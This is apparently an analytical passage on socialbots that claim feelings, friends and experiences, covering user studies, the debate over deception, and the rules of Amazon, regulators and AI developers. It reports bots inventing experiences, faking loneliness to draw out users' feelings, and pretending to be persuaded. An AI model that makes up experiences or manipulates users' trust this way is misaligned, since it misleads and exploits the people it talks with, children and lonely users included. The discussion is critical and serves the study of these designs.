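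People can object to human-like language even when it doesn't fool them. In a user study by Cheng and colleagues, people felt that phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could be misleading or deceptive. The participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* quickly noticed implied feelings and opinions, and at least one of them found human-like behaviour in about 80% of the sampled outputs. Some even objected to a description of how people experience spirituality, because it suggested that the system understood the subject. But these participants were looking for human-like language, and would probably have noticed less of it in casual conversation.

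A false claim to experience may matter more when somebody needs advice. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people caring for relatives with dementia in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*. Caregivers in online communities often support one another by describing what happened in their own families, which gives their advice credibility. When the researchers told three language models to reply as peers, some of the replies implied that the model had been a caregiver too.

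The models talked about themselves less than people did. First-person singular pronouns made up 4.2% of the words in human replies, 1.7% in LLaMA's and 0.2% in GPT-4o-mini's. Goel and colleagues analysed only the text, so they don't know whether caregivers would have believed the claims. A caregiver who believed them might give the advice too much weight, whereas believing that Gunrock had watched a film would have done little harm.

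People may also change their minds about a chatbot when they learn how it works. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults talk for a month to Day, a human-like chatbot. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own." The researchers then revealed the goals and strategies they had given Day for each conversation. Some participants found this empowering, but others were disenchanted. Alexa Prize users might have been similarly divided if they had seen the script for Emora's dog, but no team appears to have shown users its scripts and asked what they thought.

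### Children and lonely users

Adult raters are a poor guide to how children saw the socialbots. Athena's designers expected some users to be children and labelled the bot's personal questions by age, so that it would talk with a child about films like Frozen. *Robots-Dont-Cry* included no children, because its raters came from Mechanical Turk. It also underrepresented people aged 50 or over, who gave only 12% of its responses but make up 46% of American adults. People in this age group, and people with little experience of voice assistants, tended to think a machine could truthfully say fewer things.

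In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two conversations to 284 young people aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both, a chatbot comforts a student whose classmates have ignored their ideas. One chatbot says, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". The other says that AI doesn't have feelings and gives similar advice in a more neutral tone.

The young people more often preferred the chatbot that claimed to care. They rated it more human-like (4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.30), felt emotionally closer to it (3.62 compared with 2.83) and trusted it slightly more. Parents were more likely than their children to choose the chatbot that was open about being a machine.

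Participants only read the conversations, and neither chatbot claimed to have a past. The chatbot that said it was a machine was also less warm, so the young people may have been rejecting its manner rather than its honesty. A fairer test would have included a warm chatbot that also said it was a machine. Kim and colleagues do cite earlier research in which this kind of disclosure reduced trust and emotional closeness even among young children, which suggests that children can understand what a chatbot tells them about itself.

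The young people who preferred the caring chatbot had poorer relationships with their families and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other one or liked both. If the same was true of socialbots, the users who most enjoyed hearing about Emora's friends may have included people with few friends. Bowden and Walker report that when Athena asked users how it could be more interesting, one answered, "i would like to develop emotional connections". It is unclear whether this person wanted a closer relationship with the bot or was only suggesting an improvement.

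Knowing that a chatbot is artificial may also offer less protection over time. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found that people in intimate relationships with AI were aware at first that their partner was virtual, but that the distinction often blurred as their partner became part of their daily routine. Few socialbot users probably reached that point, since Soper and colleagues' data averaged only 1.1 conversations per user, although a few people could still have come back every day.

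## Is it dishonest for a machine to claim opinions and experiences?

Ravichander and Black remarked, when introducing their experiment on Magnus's anecdotes, that people know machines have no feelings or experiences, so anything a machine discloses about itself is "patently disingenuous". They still thought that a machine able to draw people out could be useful in education and negotiation, and they hoped for more research on systems that build rapport with users while collecting information from them.

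Their phrase contains both an accusation and a possible excuse. "Disingenuous" means insincere, but a patent pretence, one obvious to everyone, may mislead nobody. The argument over socialbot personas is largely about how much this excuse justifies.

### The case for pretending

People already accept chatbots that play a part. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros and colleagues mention tests in which LaMDA, Google's language model for conversation, pretended to be Mount Everest. If such a bot said that climbers tickle, nobody would believe that mountains are ticklish. They also describe Elektro, a humanoid robot that Westinghouse exhibited at the 1939 World's Fair. Elektro would say that it wanted a cigarette, and an attendant would light one for it. The audience could enjoy this without believing that the robot really wanted to smoke.

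Someone could defend Emora's claims about its dog in the same way. The bot had introduced itself as a socialbot, and most users seem to have understood that they were talking to software. They could treat whatever it said about its life as a performance and join in if they liked.

The other argument for personas is that a bot without tastes is poor company. Bowden and colleagues point out that people use conversation not just to exchange facts but also to tell stories, play games, look for shared interests and confide in one another. A bot that only supplies information can't take part in most of this, so SlugBot's designers wanted future systems to have opinions and personal stories, and hoped they would be "fun companions rather than functional automata".

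They also reported as a success that the stories and games made users credit SlugBot with more personality and intelligence. A critic could cite the same result as a warning, because the persona raised users' opinion of the bot even though it was no more intelligent when it told a story than when it looked up a date.

### The case against

Socialbots mixed fact and fiction in one voice, so their users couldn't assume that everything they heard was fiction, as a theatre audience can. Chirpy Cardinal's coronavirus module offered real news headlines. In a sample dialogue from Paranjape and colleagues, the user is too tired of the news to hear more, and Chirpy says it has "read online" that remembering small, good things can help. The same bot claimed to have read novels that it hadn't. A user who knows that Chirpy is a machine still can't tell whether to trust the advice, since a machine connected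 to the internet might well have found it there.

A second objection is that the bot invites users to take a risk it doesn't share. A person who admits to feeling lonely takes a small risk, as does a listener who responds in kind. Chirpy risked nothing when it said that it missed its friends and then immediately asked how the user was feeling. Its designers tried out invented feelings like this to encourage users to share their "genuine feelings".

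Researchers could also read users' answers, because each week one member of Chirpy's team, the "UX officer", had the job of monitoring conversations for problems. This was a sensible way to improve the bot, and the team avoided publishing real conversations. But a user who confided in Chirpy because it seemed to have confided in them may not have realized that a researcher might read the reply.

Having a socialbot ask users how they are is easier to defend than having it say it misses its friends. Some users may have been glad to be asked during the pandemic, and a defender might say that people have always told their troubles to diaries and pets, which don't confide in them either. But that comparison does less to justify the claim about friends, because people write in diaries without being stirred to it by a claim of loneliness.

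### What counts as deception?

A speaker deceives people by trying to make them believe something the speaker knows is false. Under this definition, honest mistakes aren't deception, and neither is fiction that both sides understand to be fiction, such as a novel. Software has no intentions of its own, so the person to judge is the designer who wrote the line or let a language model generate it.

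Indifference is harder to classify. A team may have no wish for users to believe its bot has friends, but may not care if some do. If the team knows that many users will believe it and could easily prevent this, its indifference starts to look much like deception.

In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros and colleagues describe a broader fault called "dishonest anthropomorphism", which means designing a machine to give false signals of being human in order to exploit people's ingrained reactions. In one imagined example, a robot appears to cover its eyes but keeps watching through a camera in its neck, so people falsely believe it can't see them. A design can also exploit a reaction without changing what anyone believes. For example, someone may know that a smart speaker can't be lonely and still feel that it would be rude not to answer kindly.

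The table applies both ideas to four claims that socialbots made, starting with the easiest to judge.

| Claim | Bot | What a user might wrongly believe | Is it deception? | Does it exploit a human reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My favorite movie is Matrix." | Alquist | The bot has watched the film | Not by itself | Barely |
| "I'm not a big fan of cats." | Chirpy Cardinal | The user can change the bot's mind | Probably, if the bot pretends to be persuaded | Somewhat |
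| A dream about a starmaid | SlugBot | The machine dreams | Not if the user has asked for a story | Barely |
| "I've been missing my friends a lot" | Chirpy Cardinal | The bot has friends and misses them | Depends on what the designers expected users to believe | Yes |

Alquist's claim to have a favourite film is the easiest to defend. The bot looked the answer up in its stored facts about itself, so a user who learned that its favourite was The Matrix had learned something true about its design. The user might also assume that the bot had watched the film, but Alquist hadn't said so. Gunrock went further with its line about Crazy Rich Asians, because the viewing and the recommendation behind it never happened. The only defence is that users may have taken the line as play.

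Chirpy's dislike of cats was the kind of opinion its team collected from Twitter. Paranjape and colleagues put "own" in quotation marks when they describe the bot's opinions, so they knew the opinions weren't really the bot's. Borrowing a view is a minor matter, and the bot could have made the same joke honestly by saying that someone online accuses cats of not respecting personal space.

The greater problem is that Chirpy sometimes appeared to change its mind. In one sample dialogue, it asks why the user likes cats, and the user says that they are fluffy. "Now that I think about it", Chirpy answers, one good reason to like cats is that they purr. Chirpy was following a policy of disagreeing at first and then agreeing, and its designers describe no step in which it weighed the user's reason. The policy is meant to make users feel persuasive, even though they haven't persuaded anyone. This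 fits the definition of deception better than anything else in the table, though the stakes are so low that few users would feel wronged.

SlugBot's dream is harder to judge because it suits a machine, and a reasonable person could be unsure whether a computer might have something like dreams. So the rule Athena's team adopted, that a bot should speak only as a machine, doesn't guarantee honesty, because it removes the claims users can most easily reject but leaves some they can't check.

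The way SlugBot introduced the dream keeps it from being dishonest. The user had asked for a "kid story", and SlugBot answered, "Alright, I'll tell you the story", so the user knew to expect a story. The same dream would have been much more likely to mislead if SlugBot had mentioned it during a chat about how computers work. But the request also suggests that a child may have been listening, and a child could understand that the starmaid is make-believe and still believe that SlugBot sleeps.

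In the full introduction, Chirpy said that it had been feeling down, missed its friends and was finding it hard to focus. Deception is difficult to prove, because Paranjape and colleagues measured the length of users' replies but not what users believed, and nothing they wrote shows that they wanted anyone to think the friends were real. The charge of dishonest anthropomorphism is much easier to sustain, because the line imitates a person confiding their feelings in order to get users to confide theirs. It was also used when a great many people really were missing their friends, and nothing indicated that Chirpy's account was fictional.

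### Critics who had built a socialbot

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough criticism from within dialogue research in *Mirages*. They argue that designers should avoid giving machines human features without good reason, and they object to personas, preferences and opinions as well as claims about eating or having a family. Two of them, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, had previously worked on Alana, the socialbot with the Persona component.

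Much of Abercrombie and colleagues' argument applies even when no one is fooled. Like the Gunrock team, they cite research showing that people treat machines socially even when they know they are machines. If this habit is mostly automatic, as they argue, telling users that they are talking to a socialbot corrects their beliefs but may not change their reactions much. They add that lonely people may be especially prone to this, and that children have been unsure whether voice assistants have feelings. They also worry that users who trust a friendly, natural-sounding system will trust the facts it gives them.

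They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Roger Scruton, who noted that a painter puts only lines and patches of colour on a canvas, yet the viewer sees a face. They argue that a system likewise seems human because of many features together, not any single one. This is a problem for judging a bot one sentence at a time, as the table above does. A favourite film or a remark about cats is harmless, but a bot with a hundred such lines, a woman's name and a pleasant voice may still give an impression that no individual line would.

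Abercrombie and colleagues also argue that a system without agency can't be responsible for what it says. For example, when a user recommends a musician (transcribed as "clear fournier"), SlugBot replies, "I will definitely check it out." From a person, this would be a weak promise, but SlugBot's designers wrote it only as a polite way to change the subject.

### Replies to the critics

One objection is that avoiding such claims would make conversation worse. Abercrombie and colleagues illustrate their approach with the question "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?" Their preferred answer avoids the word "I" and explains that generative language models have no physical form, and that the data used to develop this one suggests many people enjoy the sensation. The answer is accurate, but someone who wanted to chat might not ask a second question. Athena's joke that it could only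 "eat electricity" shows that a bot can admit it has no body without lecturing, although Abercrombie and colleagues would presumably still consider the joke human-like.

The critics accept that context matters, and say that shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner is less of a concern than treating a "social" or "empathetic" system as human. They and SlugBot's designers disagree most directly about bots built for company. The designers see the strongest reason to give these bots a personality, while the critics think people are most likely to form a misplaced attachment to them.

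The philosopher John Danaher, whom Gros and colleagues cite in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, offered a different defence in 2020. He argued that a robot that seems to have a feeling it lacks isn't really deceiving anyone. We judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, and a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares gives us the same sort of evidence. He applied the term "betrayal" only to robots that hide an ability, such as one with a concealed camera in its neck.

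This defence only weakly supports a bot like Chirpy, which switched between talking as a person and as a machine. If, following Danaher's distinction, concealed abilities matter most, Chirpy's users may have had less reason to mind its invented friends than to mind not knowing who might read their answers.

Gros and colleagues anticipate the objection that critics of human-like chatbots are "missing the point" because imitating people has been a goal of the field since Alan Turing. They answer that designers should first ask where it does any good for a machine to pretend to be human. People in their survey thought a machine could truthfully say most of the lines of dialogue they rated, so a designer could drop the impossible claims and keep most of the conversation. The researchers compare the temptation to keep those claims with what happened with social media feeds, which companies tuned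 for engagement and later had to correct.

This position seems easier to defend than a ban on all opinions, since it rules out claims about walks and missing friends but still lets a bot have a favourite film. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't complete. They say that they need better evidence about when deception does harm, and that they had no wish to be "the robot police". They also warn that if all reputable chatbots stopped pretending, people might become easier targets for a malicious one, so the public would need to learn that such systems exist.

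### What Amazon required

Amazon made sure users knew they were talking to a bot, but otherwise left the matter mostly to the teams. Besides the fixed opening line, users heard a brief message before the conversation. Khatri and colleagues say this message changed during the 2018 competition and was meant to keep users informed about the current phase. The opening line did not warn users that a bot might make up stories about itself, and such a warning was not part of the message's stated purpose.

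Amazon's rules for the 2023 round required bots to use English, follow the content policies for all Alexa skills and avoid asking for personal data. Teams had to clear "questionable or controversial" material with Amazon in advance, and Amazon could disqualify any bot that it decided had caused harm. It could also restrict long runs of jokes or quiz questions. These requirements don't mention claims to be human or to have had human experiences. An Amazon reviewer could have treated a bot's invented bereavement as questionable, but the wording didn't require teams to submit a harmless-looking invented story about a dog.

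Amazon also didn't ask prospective teams how their bots would describe themselves. The ten questions on its application form included how teams wanted users to feel at the end of a conversation and how they would make it engaging. Athena's team therefore set itself a stricter limit than the competition did, and Emora's team broke no stated rule by making its bot a student.

### What the law and AI developers require

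Laws on chatbots mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine. A 2018 California law made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. A socialbot chatting about cats was doing neither, and it had already identified itself. Gros and colleagues report complaints that the law was badly drafted and hard to enforce, and objections on free speech grounds. More recent laws are broader. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to let people know they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, and a California law passed in 2025 requires a notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

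None of these rules requires a chatbot to tell the truth about its experiences. A bot could disclose that it is an AI and still claim to own a dog. General consumer law might go further in some cases. Abercrombie and colleagues note that existing American rules against deceptive trade practices may apply to chatbots. Those rules would be more relevant if a bot invented an experience to sell something, for example by claiming that a mattress had cured its back pain.

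Developers' guidelines address claims of experience more directly, and they differ. When DeepMind trained a dialogue system in 2022, it penalised replies that appeared to show "preference, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", and it had separate rules against claiming a human identity or bodily experiences. Alquist's claim to have a favourite film would have broken the first rule, and Emora's claims about its basketball games would have broken the rule on bodily experiences. Joanne Jang, then in charge of model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory would invite confusion and unhealthy dependence. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 lets businesses give Claude a persona, but Claude must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. The constitution also exempts role-play that the user has set up from its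 honesty rules. That exemption would cover a dream told to someone who had asked for a story, but not an unprompted claim to miss friends.
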